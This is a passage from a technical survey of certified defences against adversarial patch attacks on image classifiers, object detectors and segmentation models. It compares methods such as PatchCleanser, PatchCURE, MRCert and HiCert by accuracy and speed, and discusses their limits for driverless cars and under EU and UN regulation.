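The ranges include every possible value, but they can be much too wide. Suppose one feature equals a + b and another equals b, where a is an ordinary pixel with the value 0.5 and b is a pixel inside the patch. The first feature is always larger by 0.5. Interval bounds treat the two separately and give ranges of 0.5 to 1.5 and 0 to 1, which overlap, so the bounds don't show which is larger. The method avoids this problem in the last layer by computing the difference between scores directly, but it still loses precision in the earlier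 layers.

Training can make the bounds more useful if the loss uses the worst-case lead over each rival class in place of the ordinary scores, because this favours weights that keep the ranges narrow. Covering every patch position during training is slow. On CIFAR-10, whose images are 32 pixels wide, a small network needed 56.4 hours of processor time to learn to resist patches of 2 by 2 pixels. Training on ten random positions at a time took 0.8 hours and lowered certified accuracy only from 39.9% to 35.6%. The time saved made it practical to train a larger network, which reached a certified accuracy of 51.9% for a 2-pixel square and 30.3% for a 5-pixel square.

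The larger network resistant to 5-pixel squares classified only 47.8% of clean images correctly, although the same design can reach about 89%. Training caused most of the loss in certified accuracy. In three smaller networks, it had reduced average clean accuracy to 33.9%. Against 5-pixel squares, their average certified accuracy was 24.9% and their average accuracy under an actual attack was 29.1%. The true worst case lay between those two figures, so loose bounds accounted for at most 4.2 percentage points of the loss.

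The same networks can also be checked against other shapes with the same number of pixels. When the 25 altered pixels formed a line instead of a square, certified accuracy fell only from 30.3% to 29.0% on CIFAR-10, but from 59.7% to 32.4% on handwritten digits. Resistance to squares therefore carries over to other shapes less reliably than the paper's summary suggests.

*Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches* says its method is unlikely to scale to ImageNet. Each of the 37,249 positions of a 32-pixel patch would need its own pass through a much larger network.

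### Letting strips of the image vote

*(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) uses a simpler argument that works on larger images. A classifier predicts a label from one vertical strip of the image at a time, with the rest blanked out. Each prediction counts as one vote, and the label with the most votes wins. A patch can change only the votes from the strips it touches.

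An image 224 pixels wide has 224 strips that are 19 pixels wide, one starting at each column, if strips that run off the right edge continue on the left. A patch 32 pixels wide that covers columns 101 to 132 touches the 50 strips that start in columns 83 to 132. In general, a patch m pixels wide touches m + s − 1 strips of width s.

The other 174 votes cannot change. In the worst case, all 50 strips had voted for the correct label and the attacker switches them all to the same rival. Each switch takes one vote from the leader and gives it to the rival, so the lead shrinks by two. A lead of more than 2 × 50 = 100 votes is therefore safe. If "dog" has 150 votes and "cat" has 40, "dog" still wins by 100 to 90 after the worst possible patch. If "dog" starts with 145 and "cat" with 50, "cat" could win by 100 to 95.

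Levine and Feizi also let the classifier abstain on a strip that shows nothing useful, or vote for several classes when the strip is ambiguous. The argument still holds, because each strip adds at most one vote to any class.

The method grew out of randomized smoothing, in which a classifier labels many randomly altered copies of an image. An earlier defence against scattered pixel changes showed the classifier 45 randomly chosen pixels out of 784. There are about 4 × 10^73 ways to choose them, so that defence could only estimate the vote from a sample, and its guarantee held only with high probability. With 224 strips, a computer can count every vote and the guarantee is exact, which is why Levine and Feizi call their method derandomized.

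They also tried square blocks instead of strips. A block 65 pixels wide shows about as many pixels as a 19-pixel strip, and a 32-pixel patch touches 18% of the blocks, compared with 22% of the strips. But strips gave better certified accuracy in their experiments because the classifier was more often right on strips. Using blocks also requires a vote for each of 50,176 positions.

Against a 5-pixel square on CIFAR-10, strip voting reached 57.6% certified accuracy and 83.8% clean accuracy, compared with 30.3% and 47.8% for interval bounds. Training took about 2.5 hours for strip voting and 15.4 for interval bounds. On handwritten digits, interval bounds remained better, with 60.4% certified accuracy compared with 52.4%. On ImageNet, strip voting certified 13.9% of images against a 42-pixel patch, with 44.6% clean accuracy. These low figures are unsurprising, since each strip shows only a small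 part of the image and the classifier must choose among 1,000 classes.

A better classifier can improve the result without any change to the proof. Smoothed vision transformers use the same vote but replace the convolutional network with a transformer, which handles missing parts of an image better and can skip the blank tiles. *PATCHCURE* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) compared the two on ImageNet with a patch covering 2% of the image. The transformer raised certified accuracy from 14.0% to 38.2% and clean accuracy from 44.4% to 73.2%. Two related designs, ViP and ECViT, reached 40.4% and 41.7% certified accuracy. All three are slow in their most robust versions. The smoothed transformer handled 0.8 images a second, compared with 191.7 for an undefended transformer on the same graphics card.

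### Small receptive fields and capped evidence

Neighbouring strips share most of their pixels, so classifying each one separately repeats a lot of work. A network with small receptive fields needs only one pass, and a patch can corrupt only the features whose fields it touches. Along one side of the image, the number is at most

⌈(p + r − 1) / s⌉

where p is the width of the patch, r is the width of the receptive field, s is the distance between neighbouring fields, and the brackets mean rounding up. For the strips, with p = 32, r = 19 and s = 1, the formula gives 50 again.

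BagNet is a version of the convolutional network ResNet-50 with smaller filters. If each feature depends on a square 17 pixels wide and neighbouring squares start 8 pixels apart, a 32×32-pixel patch can corrupt at most six features in each direction, or 36 of the 676 in a 224×224-pixel image. In an ordinary ResNet-50, the same patch could corrupt nearly all the features.

A defence must limit the influence of corrupted features as well as their number, because a few very large values can outweigh everything else, as in the earlier example with 49 cells. Clipped BagNet caps the evidence that each feature can contribute. PatchGuard looks for a group of neighbouring features that gives one class unusually strong support, and masks that group before adding up the rest. Strip voting also caps the evidence, because each strip can give a class at most one vote.

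These defences are nearly as fast as an undefended network. In the comparison by Xiang, Wu and colleagues, PatchGuard processed 177.4 images a second and Clipped BagNet 181.5. But certified accuracy on ImageNet was only 26.0% for PatchGuard, 22.7% for BagCert and 7.1% for Clipped BagNet. Small regions often do not contain enough information to identify an object. PatchGuard's clean accuracy was 54.6%, while ordinary networks exceed 80%.

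### Masking a patch in an unknown position

PatchCleanser, by Xiang and colleagues, gives the classifier most of the image. Masking the whole patch with a blank square removes the attacker's influence, and a good classifier can usually still recognise the object. The defender doesn't know where the patch is, so PatchCleanser tries a set of masks chosen so that, wherever a permitted patch is, at least one mask covers it completely.

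For an image n pixels wide, a patch p pixels wide and k masks along each side, the distance s between neighbouring masks and the width m of each mask are

s = ⌈(n − p + 1) / k⌉

m = p + s − 1

With n = 224, p = 32 and k = 6, the division gives 32.2, which rounds up to s = 33, so m = 64. Along each side, the masks start at pixels 0, 33, 66, 99, 132 and 160, with the last one shifted back to fit inside the image. The mask that starts at 33 covers every patch that starts between 33 and 65, and the next mask covers those that start between 66 and 98. Six positions across and six down make 36 masks, each hiding about 8% of the image.

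In the first round, the classifier labels the image once under each of the 36 masks. If all the labels agree, as they usually do on a clean image, PatchCleanser returns that label.

If the labels from the single masks disagree, some masks may have hidden a patch and restored the correct label. The majority label could still be wrong, because most of the masks leave the patch visible. PatchCleanser therefore keeps each mask that produced a minority label and adds every mask in the set in turn as a second mask. If all the resulting labels agree, it returns that minority label. If no minority label passes this test, it returns the majority label.

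The proof needs one condition, which a tester can check on the clean image: the classifier must give the correct label under every pair of masks, including the same mask twice. Suppose this holds and an attacker adds a patch. Let M be a mask that covers the patch. Any image masked by M is identical to the clean image with the same masks, so its label is correct. There are three ways for PatchCleanser to return a label, and none of them can go wrong:

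- If all the first-round labels agree, the label must be correct, because M produced one of them.
- If a minority label passes the second round, it must be correct, because M was among the second masks and produced the correct label there.
- If PatchCleanser returned a wrong majority label, M's correct label would have been in the minority. It would have passed the second round, because M had already removed the patch and every pair that includes M gives the correct label. PatchCleanser would then never have reached the majority label.

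Checking one test image against a 32-pixel patch takes 666 distinct masked versions of the image, 36 with one mask and 630 with two. The check is done during testing because it needs a clean image and the correct label. Zhou and colleagues prove in their work on MRCert that an input whose label an attacker has already changed cannot pass this check.

### How well double masking works

With a vision transformer, PatchCleanser had a clean accuracy of 83.9% on ImageNet and a certified accuracy of 62.1% against a square patch covering 2% of the image. The undefended transformer had a clean accuracy of 84.8%. The best earlier defence in the comparison had a certified accuracy of 26.0%, and none of the earlier defences reached 62.1% even on clean images.

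On CIFAR-10, PatchCleanser certified 89.1% of images against a patch covering 2.4% of the picture, about the size of the 5-pixel square in the earlier tests. Some of that improvement comes from the classifier. Xiang and colleagues enlarged the pictures to 224 pixels and used a transformer already trained on ImageNet. Without any defence, this classifier was right on 99.0% of clean images. Masking has the advantage of working with such a classifier, which defences that depend on small receptive fields cannot use.

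Larger patches need larger masks, which are more likely to hide the object. The table applies the mask formula to three patch sizes on ImageNet, with 36 masks for each size.

| Width of patch | Share of image | Width of mask | Most that two masks can hide | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 pixels | 2% | 64 pixels | 16% | 62.1% |
| 64 pixels | 8% | 90 pixels | 32% | 46.1% |
| 112 pixels | 25% | 130 pixels | 65% | 20.5% |

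A patch four times as large requires masks only about twice as large, so certified accuracy falls fairly slowly as patches grow. Overestimating the patch size therefore does limited harm. A defender who prepares for a patch 64 pixels wide when the real one is 32 loses about 16 percentage points of certified accuracy but hardly any clean accuracy.

The proof works for any set of patches as long as the masks cover them all. Xiang and colleagues showed that every rectangle covering up to 1% of the image fits inside at least one of six shapes, from 5 by 224 pixels to 224 by 5, and generated masks for those six. Two separate patches require masks in pairs, so the check must cover every combination of four masks. These larger sets of masks explain the lower certified accuracy for thin rectangles and for two patches in the earlier results.

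The proof depends on the classifier recognising partly hidden objects, so training it on masked images can also help. *CertMask* cites a later method, MSGreedyCutout, that certified 64.9% of ImageNet pictures against a patch covering 2% of the image.

The drawback of PatchCleanser is its computation time, which averaged 672 milliseconds per image with 36 masks. A faster setting took 79 milliseconds but certified only 44.3% of images, because it used fewer masks, which have to be larger. With four masks, each would be 128 pixels wide and hide a third of the picture.

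### Trading robustness for speed

PatchCURE, by Xiang, Wu and colleagues, combines small receptive fields with double masking by splitting a network into two parts. The first part runs once and has small receptive fields, so a patch can corrupt only a limited block of features. Double masking then removes blocks of features instead of blocks of pixels, so only the second part has to run again for each mask. Splitting the network at a later layer reduces this repeated computation but leaves fewer layers that can combine information from the whole picture.

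The main version uses a transformer with 12 attention layers. In the layers before a split point, each tile can exchange information only with tiles in its own group, which is either a strip 32 pixels wide across the image or a square 32 pixels wide. If the split comes before the first layer, the groups affect only the shape of the masks. The results are for ImageNet with a patch covering 2% of the picture.

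| Groups | Layers before the split | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Images per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strips | 12 | 78.3% | 44.2% | 189.9 |
| Strips | 6 | 81.8% | 47.5% | 34.4 |
| Strips | 0 | 82.2% | 47.8% | 19.7 |
| Squares | 12 | 71.3% | 46.8% | 158.1 |
| Squares | 0 | 82.5% | 61.6% | 2.0 |

The fastest version runs almost as fast as an undefended transformer and certifies more images than any voting defence. Moving the split to the start makes the strip version nearly ten times slower but adds only 3.6 points of certified accuracy, probably because the masks still hide too much. A 32-pixel patch can touch two of the seven strips, so two masks can hide four strips, or 57% of the picture. With 49 squares instead of strips, a patch can touch a block of four, so two masks hide at most 16%. PatchCleanser's masks hide the same share, and its certified accuracy is almost the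 same.

An engineer therefore has to give up either about 17 points of certified accuracy or about 99% of the speed. Running the masks in parallel on several processors would shorten the delay but not reduce the total computation. Xiang and colleagues also suggest applying PatchCleanser to only some frames in a video.

### Does a single round of masks suffice?

*CertMask* (November 2025) uses one round of masking instead of two. Its masks overlap so that several of them, six in the main tests, completely cover any possible patch. If the predictions for all the masked images agree, the system returns that label. If they disagree and one label appears exactly six times, it returns that label, on the reasoning that the six masks covering the patch must have produced it. Otherwise it returns the majority label. Its reported certified accuracy on ImageNet for a 2% patch is 75.5%, 13.4 points higher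 than PatchCleanser's.

The two figures do not represent equal guarantees. The theorems in *CertMask* prove that enough masks cover each patch, but they do not prove that the voting rule then returns the correct label, and it can fail to do so. By the paper's formula, the main test against a 32-pixel patch needs 42 × 28 = 1,176 masks. If the six masks that cover the patch restore the label "dog", a seventh hides enough of the patch to restore it too, and the other 1,169 predictions are "cat", then no label appears exactly six times and the system returns "cat". A stronger attack that also fooled the seventh prediction would fail, because "dog" would then appear exactly six times.

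The 75.5% is close to what other methods achieve when they only detect patches. Detection requires correct labels under single masks but not under pairs of masks, so *CertMask* may have measured something closer to detection than to recovery.

CertMask's claimed gain in speed also needs qualifying. Its computation grows in proportion to the number of masks, while PatchCleanser's worst case grows with the square of that number. But CertMask's 1,176 masks outnumber the 666 masked pictures that PatchCleanser needs at most with its usual 36 masks. Xiang and colleagues also describe a variant of PatchCleanser whose computation grows only in proportion to the number of masks. It keeps the full guarantee but loses some clean accuracy.

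### Raising an alarm without restoring the label

The defences so far aim for certified recovery, returning the correct label despite the patch. Certified detection guarantees only that a patch which causes a wrong label also sets off an alarm. The simplest detector labels the image without a mask and then under each mask in a covering set, and raises an alarm if any labels differ.

The proof assumes that the classifier labels the clean image correctly whichever single mask is applied. If a patch makes the unmasked label wrong, the label is still correct under the mask that covers the patch, so the two labels differ and the detector raises an alarm. More images meet this condition than meet the one for recovering the correct label, which involves pairs of masks. On ImageNet with a 2% patch, Xiang and colleagues found that a detector called Minority Reports could certify up to 74.3% of images.

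The attacker can still set off the alarm at will. This may be acceptable at a security checkpoint, where a guard can take a second look, but a driverless car has nobody to check the image. Detectors also raise false alarms on clean images, and most of their advantage disappears if these count as errors. When Minority Reports was tuned to answer correctly without an alarm on about 84% of clean images, matching PatchCleanser's rate of correct answers, it certified about 60%, no more than PatchCleanser.

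*Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2025) introduces HiCert, which can certify images that the simple detector cannot. HiCert can certify an image even if the classifier mislabels it under some masks, provided the classifier's confidence in each wrong label is below a threshold. In use, HiCert raises an alarm if the label under any mask differs from the label for the unmasked image, or if the classifier's confidence under any mask is below the threshold.

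This works because one of the masks covers the patch, so that masked picture is the same with or without the attack. If its label is correct, it differs from the wrong unmasked label and sets off the alarm. If its label is wrong, its confidence must be low, which also sets off the alarm.

The extra alarms are the problem. An older detector, PatchGuard++, does the opposite and ignores disagreements when the masked label has low confidence. Zhou, Wei and colleagues tested all three rules on ImageNet with a 32-pixel patch and the same classifier, which was right on 82.5% of clean images.

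| Detector | Certified accuracy (detection) | False alarms on correctly labelled clean images | Clean images with correct label and no alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| PatchGuard++, threshold 0.5 | 61.4% | 5.6% | 77.9% |
| Agreement under single masks | 69.3% | 16.0% | 69.3% |
| HiCert, threshold 0.5 | 77.9% | 25.6% | 61.4% |
| HiCert, threshold 0.8 | 82.0% | 48.6% | 42.4% |
| HiCert, threshold 0.9 | 82.4% | 83.4% | 13.7% |

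At the same threshold of 0.5, HiCert and PatchGuard++ exchange the two accuracy figures. The gap of only 0.1 points between clean and certified accuracy, highlighted in the HiCert paper's introduction, requires a threshold of 0.9, at which HiCert raises an alarm for five out of six correctly labelled clean images. At a threshold of 1, it would certify every image and raise an alarm for every image. A detector's certified accuracy therefore means little without its false-alarm rate.

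For systems that can tolerate alarms, HiCert's low-confidence rule also catches many ordinary mistakes. At a threshold of 0.8, 1.1% of clean images got a wrong label with neither an alarm nor a guarantee, compared with 6.6% for the simple detector. When HiCert raised no alarm on a clean image, its label was right 97.5% of the time, versus 91.3% for the simple detector.

### Recovery defences on the same test

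The final table covers only certified recovery on ImageNet against one square patch that takes up 2% of the image and can appear anywhere in it. All the figures come from Xiang, Wu and colleagues, who measured speed on a single workstation graphics card. Where a defence has several versions, the table gives the most robust one, except for PatchCURE, which appears twice. PatchCleanser scores slightly lower here than in its original paper, which used extra training images.

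The table omits interval bounds because they have no ImageNet result, and CertMask because its theorems do not establish recovery. The best defence in the table leaves more than a third of the images without a guarantee. The undefended transformer had a clean accuracy of 83.7%, so a loss of ordinary accuracy explains little of this shortfall. Most of it comes from images that the classifier gets right without masks but wrong under at least one pair of masks.

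| Defence | How it limits the patch | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Images per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clipped BagNet | Caps the evidence from small regions | 49.5% | 7.1% | 181.5 |
| Strip voting (Levine and Feizi) | Counts one vote per strip | 44.4% | 14.0% | 1.5 |
| BagCert | Uses small receptive fields | 45.3% | 22.7% | 181.4 |
| PatchGuard | Masks suspicious features | 54.6% | 26.0% | 177.4 |
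| Smoothed vision transformer | Counts one vote per strip | 73.2% | 38.2% | 0.8 |
| ViP | Counts votes from image regions | 75.8% | 40.4% | 0.8 |
| ECViT | Counts votes from image regions | 78.6% | 41.7% | 2.3 |
| PatchCURE, fastest | Masks pairs of feature blocks | 78.3% | 44.2% | 189.9 |
| PatchCleanser | Masks pairs of image blocks | 82.5% | 61.1% | 2.1 |
| PatchCURE, most robust | Masks pairs of image blocks | 82.5% | 61.6% | 2.0 |

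## What a proof of patch robustness is worth in a deployed system

A certified accuracy of 61% is measured on a test set of clean, labelled photographs. A deployed camera supplies unlabelled images, any of which may already contain a patch, so nobody can tell whether a given image resembles the test images in the 61% or the others. An engineer who wants to rely on the system's answer for one image needs a certificate for that image.

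### Certifying an image that may already carry a patch

Yatsura, Sakmann and colleagues (2022), in *Certified Defences Against Adversarial Patch Attacks on Semantic Segmentation*, showed what such a certificate has to prove. Let z be the image received and x the image the camera would have taken without a patch. If z differs from x only inside one small square, then x differs from z only inside the same square, so x belongs to A(z). A proof about every image in A(z) therefore covers x, although nobody has seen x:

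if D(z′) = D(z) for every z′ in A(z), then D(z) = D(x)

The certificate means that a patch has not changed the system's answer. The answer can still be wrong, because the system may make mistakes even when there is no patch.

Voting defences can issue this certificate by counting the votes on the received image. In the earlier example, with 224 strips and a patch that touches 50 of them, a lead of more than 100 votes is enough. But the attacker may already have cut the lead by 100, so a certificate is sure to survive an attack only if the clean image has a lead of more than 200, such as 213 votes to 11. In tests by Zhou and colleagues on ImageNet with a 32-pixel patch, their voting defence certified 41.2% of clean images, but only 12.1% were sure to keep the certificate after any attack.

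Double masking labels clean images more accurately, but it cannot certify an image once an attacker has changed its predicted label. When the true label is unknown, an image passes the check only if every pair of masks leaves the unmasked label unchanged. Suppose a patch has changed "stop sign" to "speed limit" on an image that would have passed the check when clean. One of the masks covers the patch and restores "stop sign", which differs from the unmasked label, so the check fails. PatchCleanser still returns "stop sign", as proved, but the user cannot tell that this answer is guaranteed.

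### How MRCert uses up to four masks

MRCert, the defence that Zhou and colleagues propose, no longer compares everything with the unmasked label. It chooses a label in up to four steps:

1. If every pair of masks leaves the unmasked label unchanged, return that label.
2. Otherwise, look for a single mask whose label survives every further pair of masks, and return that label.
3. If there is none, look for two masks whose joint label survives every further pair, and return that label.
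4. If this also fails, return the unmasked label.

A label from step 1 gets a certificate if it also stays the same under every set of three masks. A label from step 2 gets one if, with some single mask in place, it stays the same under every additional set of three, for four masks in total. Labels from steps 3 and 4 never get a certificate.

The proof needs four masks because it has to cover every image in A(z). If z already has a patch, some of those images have two. A wrong label cannot pass any of the first three steps on such an image, because it would have to hold under every pair of masks, and one pair covers both patches and restores the correct label. If a clean image keeps its label under every set of four masks, every attacked version of it gets both the correct label and a certificate.

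Zhou and colleagues compared MRCert with PatchCURE on ImageNet, using the same underlying network for both. For the results on attacked images, they attacked 500 randomly chosen photographs with full access to that network, but did not target the steps that recover the label.

| Measure | PatchCURE, 16 pixels | MRCert, 16 pixels | PatchCURE, 32 pixels | MRCert, 32 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images: correct label | 81.6% | 81.3% | 81.4% | 81.3% |
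| Clean images: correct label and certificate | 63.5% | 57.8% | 53.4% | 39.5% |
| Clean images: certificate sure to survive any attack | Impossible | 38.7% | Impossible | 15.6% |
| Attacked images: correct label | 67.6% | 62.4% | 62.2% | 49.0% |
| Adversarial certified accuracy | 0% | 35.1% | 0% | 24.8% |

The last row counts only images on which the patch made the unmasked label wrong, and gives the share that received both the correct label and a certificate. PatchCURE always scores zero here because it can certify only the unmasked label, which is wrong on all of these images. The zeros therefore don't measure how well it resists attacks, and it labelled more of the attacked images correctly than MRCert did. MRCert gets fewer answers right but identifies some of the answers that a user can trust.

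An attack aimed at MRCert's recovery steps might lower the 24.8%, though the proof sets a lower bound, which was 15.6% on the full validation set. Results were much better on ImageNette, an easier task with only ten classes, where adversarial certified accuracy was 88.1% for the smaller patch and 80.2% for the larger one. Traffic signs may be closer to ImageNette than to ImageNet in difficulty, but Zhou and colleagues did not test them.

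Clean images often lack a certificate, so a missing certificate is not a sign of an attack. When certifying against 32-pixel patches, MRCert gave a correct, certified label to fewer than half of the clean ImageNet photographs. A system that ignored every uncertified answer would therefore discard many answers even without an attack.

### A sticker's share of the frame and of the sign

These percentages depend on which image the proof is about. Suppose a sticker covers 20% of a sign, and the sign fills 5% of the camera frame. The sticker then covers 1% of the frame, which is well within the usual threat model, but 20% of an image cropped to the sign.

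A sign also fills more of the frame as a car approaches it. The figures in the table are for a frame of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels, a focal length of 1,000 pixels and a sign 75 centimetres wide, treated as a square.

| Distance | Width of sign | Sign's share of frame | Sticker's share of frame | Sticker's share of crop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m | 38 pixels | 0.07% | 0.01% | 20% |
| 10 m | 75 pixels | 0.27% | 0.05% | 20% |
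| 5 m | 150 pixels | 1.1% | 0.2% | 20% |
| 2.3 m | 326 pixels | 5.1% | 1.0% | 20% |

When a sign is 20 metres away, a patch covering 1% of the frame is much larger than the sign and could hide it completely. No method can guarantee the label of a sign that the threat model allows the attacker to hide, so this kind of guarantee cannot apply to the sign until the car is about 5 metres away, when it is too late to brake.

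The proof therefore has to apply to the crop, where the sticker's share stays the same throughout the approach. Once software resizes the crop to 224 pixels, the sticker covers the same area as a square 100 pixels wide. PatchCleanser certified only about a fifth of ImageNet photographs against a slightly larger patch, 112 pixels wide. A sign classifier might do better because signs are simpler than most ImageNet objects, but two masks, each large enough to cover such a patch, can still hide most of the sign.

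Certificates that remain valid on attacked images only cover smaller patches. Zhou and colleagues report that PatchCURE could not certify any image against two patches of 48 pixels or more. MRCert's guarantee for images attacked with one patch depends on the same two-patch condition, so it would also cover no images at that size. On a 75-centimetre sign that fills the crop, 48 pixels equal the width of a 16-centimetre sticker.

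Cropping can also break the proof's assumption that the image outside the patch stays the same. A detector chooses where to crop, and a patch can shift its box. If the box moves by a few pixels, every pixel of the resized crop may change, which would put the attacked crop outside A(x) even if the sticker is small. A proof for the classifier is therefore incomplete without a proof that the detector finds the sign and crops it in the same way.

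### Posters, several patches and unknown sizes

A poster over the whole sign defeats the certificate, even though the proof remains valid. If the poster shows an ordinary speed limit sign, the crop looks like a clean picture of one, so the masked versions will tend to agree and the system may well certify "speed limit". The same applies to the pictures that made two commercial cars display false signs, because each picture fills its own crop and there is no small patch to remove.

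Defending against several stickers on one sign requires more masks. Zhou and colleagues outline an extension of MRCert to more patches but leave its formal proof and implementation for later work. An attacker can therefore fall outside the threat model by dividing the same area among several stickers.

Size is also a problem because the defender has to choose the masks before seeing the patch. *ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022) presents a defence for detectors that runs without knowing the patch's size, shape or position. The researchers still had to specify all three to prove anything, and they point out that nobody can certify robustness against an attacker with unknown or unlimited abilities. If a real patch is larger than MRCert assumes, the system may still issue a certificate, with no sign that it is invalid.

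### How long a certificate takes

Certifying the 50,000 images of the ImageNet validation set with MRCert took 34 hours on one graphics card:

34 × 3,600 / 50,000 = 2.4 seconds per image

A camera taking 30 frames a second records 73 frames in the time it takes to compute one certificate, about 2.4 seconds. A car at 30 mph covers about 33 metres in that time, more than twice the 15 metres it needs to stop under hard braking. If it first detects a sign 30 metres away, it will have passed the sign before the certificate is ready.

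Certification takes this long because there are so many mask combinations. With a set of 36 masks, applying one or two at a time gives 666 masked images, but applying up to four gives 66,711. MRCert reduces the work by masking features partway through the network, as PatchCURE does. Certifying every frame would still take about 73 such cards. If each card processed different frames, the system would keep up with the camera, but each result would arrive 2.4 seconds late. To shorten the delay, the cards would have to divide up the masks for a single image.

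Faster defences give weaker guarantees. PatchCURE's fastest version can easily process images as quickly as the camera supplies them, but it cannot certify a successfully attacked image. Xiang and colleagues estimate that the more robust defences typically need 10 to 100 times the computation of an undefended model. The resulting delay may be acceptable for a face check at a door or for recorded video, where a few seconds hardly matter.

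### An alarm when no person can take over

Certified detection takes less computation, but someone or something has to respond to the alarm. Zhou and colleagues assume in their work on HiCert that the system switches to a fallback. *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* (2025) describes frequent use of the fallback as a weakness of certified detection.

A driverless car would use the fallback very often. The simplest detector has a false-alarm rate of 16.0% on ImageNet, which would mean about five false alarms a second for a camera taking 30 frames a second. Engineers could require the alarm to last for several frames, but neighbouring frames look alike, so many false alarms would last that long too. The car would also not respond to a real attack until those frames had passed.

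The car could respond by keeping its last trusted reading, checking a map, slowing down or stopping. Each response has drawbacks, and an attacker may be trying to cause it. To trigger one, a patch only has to make the masked labels disagree, which is easier than producing a chosen wrong label. Lorenz and Kwiatkowska (2021), in *Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors*, demonstrated the general problem by tampering with a model's training so that they could trigger its fallback at will, but someone with a patch would not need access to the training.

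The value of an alarm depends on how much delay or danger the fallback response causes. A robot arm that pauses over a table loses a few seconds. A car that slows down near a junction because its reading of a sign may be wrong loses little more, but one that stops on a motorway creates a new danger.

The absence of an alarm from a certified detector gives less assurance than it seems to. Yatsura and colleagues explain that certified detection cannot provide a certificate in use, because the proof requires checking the clean image as well as the received one. Without the clean image, an operator cannot tell whether the guarantee applied to the scene. In the HiCert experiments, when a detector could not certify an image, an attack nearly always produced a harmful version that raised no alarm.

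### Detection, segmentation and video

The guarantees described so far concern one label for a whole image. *DetectorGuard* (2021) gave the first proof for object detectors, but it covers only hiding attacks. ObjectSeeker, which extends this work, splits the image in two along each of 30 vertical and 30 horizontal lines, then runs an ordinary detector on all 120 parts and the full image. If a patch lies entirely on one side of a line, the part on the other side is free of it. If the detector can still find the object in that part, the attacker cannot hide it. A final step merges duplicate boxes without discarding the evidence that the proof depends on.

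The table shows certified recall, the share of all labelled objects that no permitted patch can hide. The patch is one square covering 1% of the image. VOC and COCO are standard sets of everyday photographs. The detector was set to find 80% of VOC objects and 60% of COCO objects with no attack.

| Position of patch | DetectorGuard, VOC | ObjectSeeker, VOC | DetectorGuard, COCO | ObjectSeeker, COCO |
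|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far from the object | 32.7% | 58.9% | 13.7% | 41.5% |
| Close to the object | 25.1% | 46.7% | 8.0% | 28.8% |
| On the object | 12.0% | 18.0% | 3.0% | 15.5% |

A sticker on a sign or a print on a shirt belongs in the last row, where the guarantees are weakest. Even these figures use a generous definition of success, because a box counts if it has the right class (which DetectorGuard does not guarantee) and overlaps the object at all. A planner that needs to know where a pedestrian is standing would need a much stricter guarantee.

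The proof also does not rule out false detections, which the tests on commercial cars suggest are easier to cause. ObjectSeeker may help such an attack, since it can keep a box that appears in only one half of the image. Xiang and colleagues also tried two smaller patches and certified 5.1% of objects with patches on them, but they checked only a sample of the possible positions, so this figure is an estimate and not fully proven.

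Speed is less of an obstacle here than with MRCert. Xiang and colleagues report that eight graphics cards and other improvements reduced processing time to 40 milliseconds per image, or 25 images a second.

For segmentation, Yatsura and colleagues make several versions of the image, each showing only some of its columns, and use another model to fill in the rest. They then segment each version and take a majority vote on each pixel's label. With five versions, a patch can affect at most two. If all five give a pixel the same label in the clean image, at least three will still do so under any patch attack, so the majority label won't change.

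On ADE20K, a set of varied indoor and outdoor scenes, this method certified the correct label for 46.2% of pixels against a patch covering 0.5% of the image. But on clean images, it reduced a standard measure of overlap with the true outlines from 53.1% to 24.9%. Most of the certified pixels belong to large areas. The certified share averaged 41.3% for large classes, such as road and sky, but 13.0% over all classes. The guarantee is therefore likely to be much weaker for a distant pedestrian than for the road. The detection version left the segmentation unchanged and certified 63.6% of pixels against a 1% patch, but raised false alerts on 20.0% of correctly labelled pixels.

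Proofs for video are further behind. *CertMask* lists video as future work. *PatchZero* (2022) defends video classifiers without a proof. It compares its defence with ordinary video compression because no reliable patch defence for video was available. Its test used 202 short clips in which the patch stayed in the same place in every frame. A roadside patch seen from a moving car shifts and grows from frame to frame, so the test is only weak evidence about driving.

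Certifying individual frames would not be enough for a car with spatial memorization, because a single false sign in an uncertified stretch could stay in memory until the car had passed the spot. Engineers could require a certificate before the car stores a sign, but the car would then store many real signs late or not at all.

### What laws and standards ask for

Article 15 of the EU AI Act covers patches as a kind of adversarial example. It requires makers of high-risk systems to take measures, where appropriate, to "prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for" such attacks (text published by the Future of Life Institute). A filter, a certified defence or an alarm with a fallback could each count. The article does not specify a patch size, a test or a minimum certified accuracy.

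An amending regulation has postponed these duties to December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and August 2028 for those built into products, according to Leaseurope (2026), a trade body for leasing companies.

The Act also has little direct force over cars. It amends Regulations 2018/858 and 2019/2144, which govern vehicle approval (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act EN Omnibus Redline*, 2026). Article 2 excludes AI systems covered by those regulations from most of the Act, including Article 15. Instead, the Commission must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes further rules under the vehicle regulations. Article 15 does apply directly to systems that identify people remotely by their faces.

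To get a new vehicle model approved under UN Regulation 155, a manufacturer must have a system for managing cybersecurity, assess the risks to that model, and carry out "appropriate and sufficient testing" of its security measures. The regulation's list of threats mainly concerns communications, software and updates. A manufacturer could include adversarial patches in its risk assessment, but the regulation does not prescribe a test for them.

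Two voluntary documents address the technical problem more directly, but neither specifies how robust a system must be to patches. ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 specification on AI safety in road vehicles, guides manufacturers in setting safety requirements for AI components and showing that they have met them. NIST's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning classifies adversarial examples as evasion attacks and gives engineers and regulators a common vocabulary.

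A manufacturer can choose its own threat model. It could truthfully report a high certified accuracy for a patch covering 1% of the frame, even though that figure is almost no evidence of robustness to a sticker on a distant sign. Nolte et al. (2024), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, identify shortcomings in the Act's provisions and aim to inform the benchmarks and measurement methods foreseen in Article 15(2). A useful benchmark for patches would have to fix the sticker's size relative to the object, the number of stickers and the time allowed for an answer, and report false alarms alongside certified accuracy.
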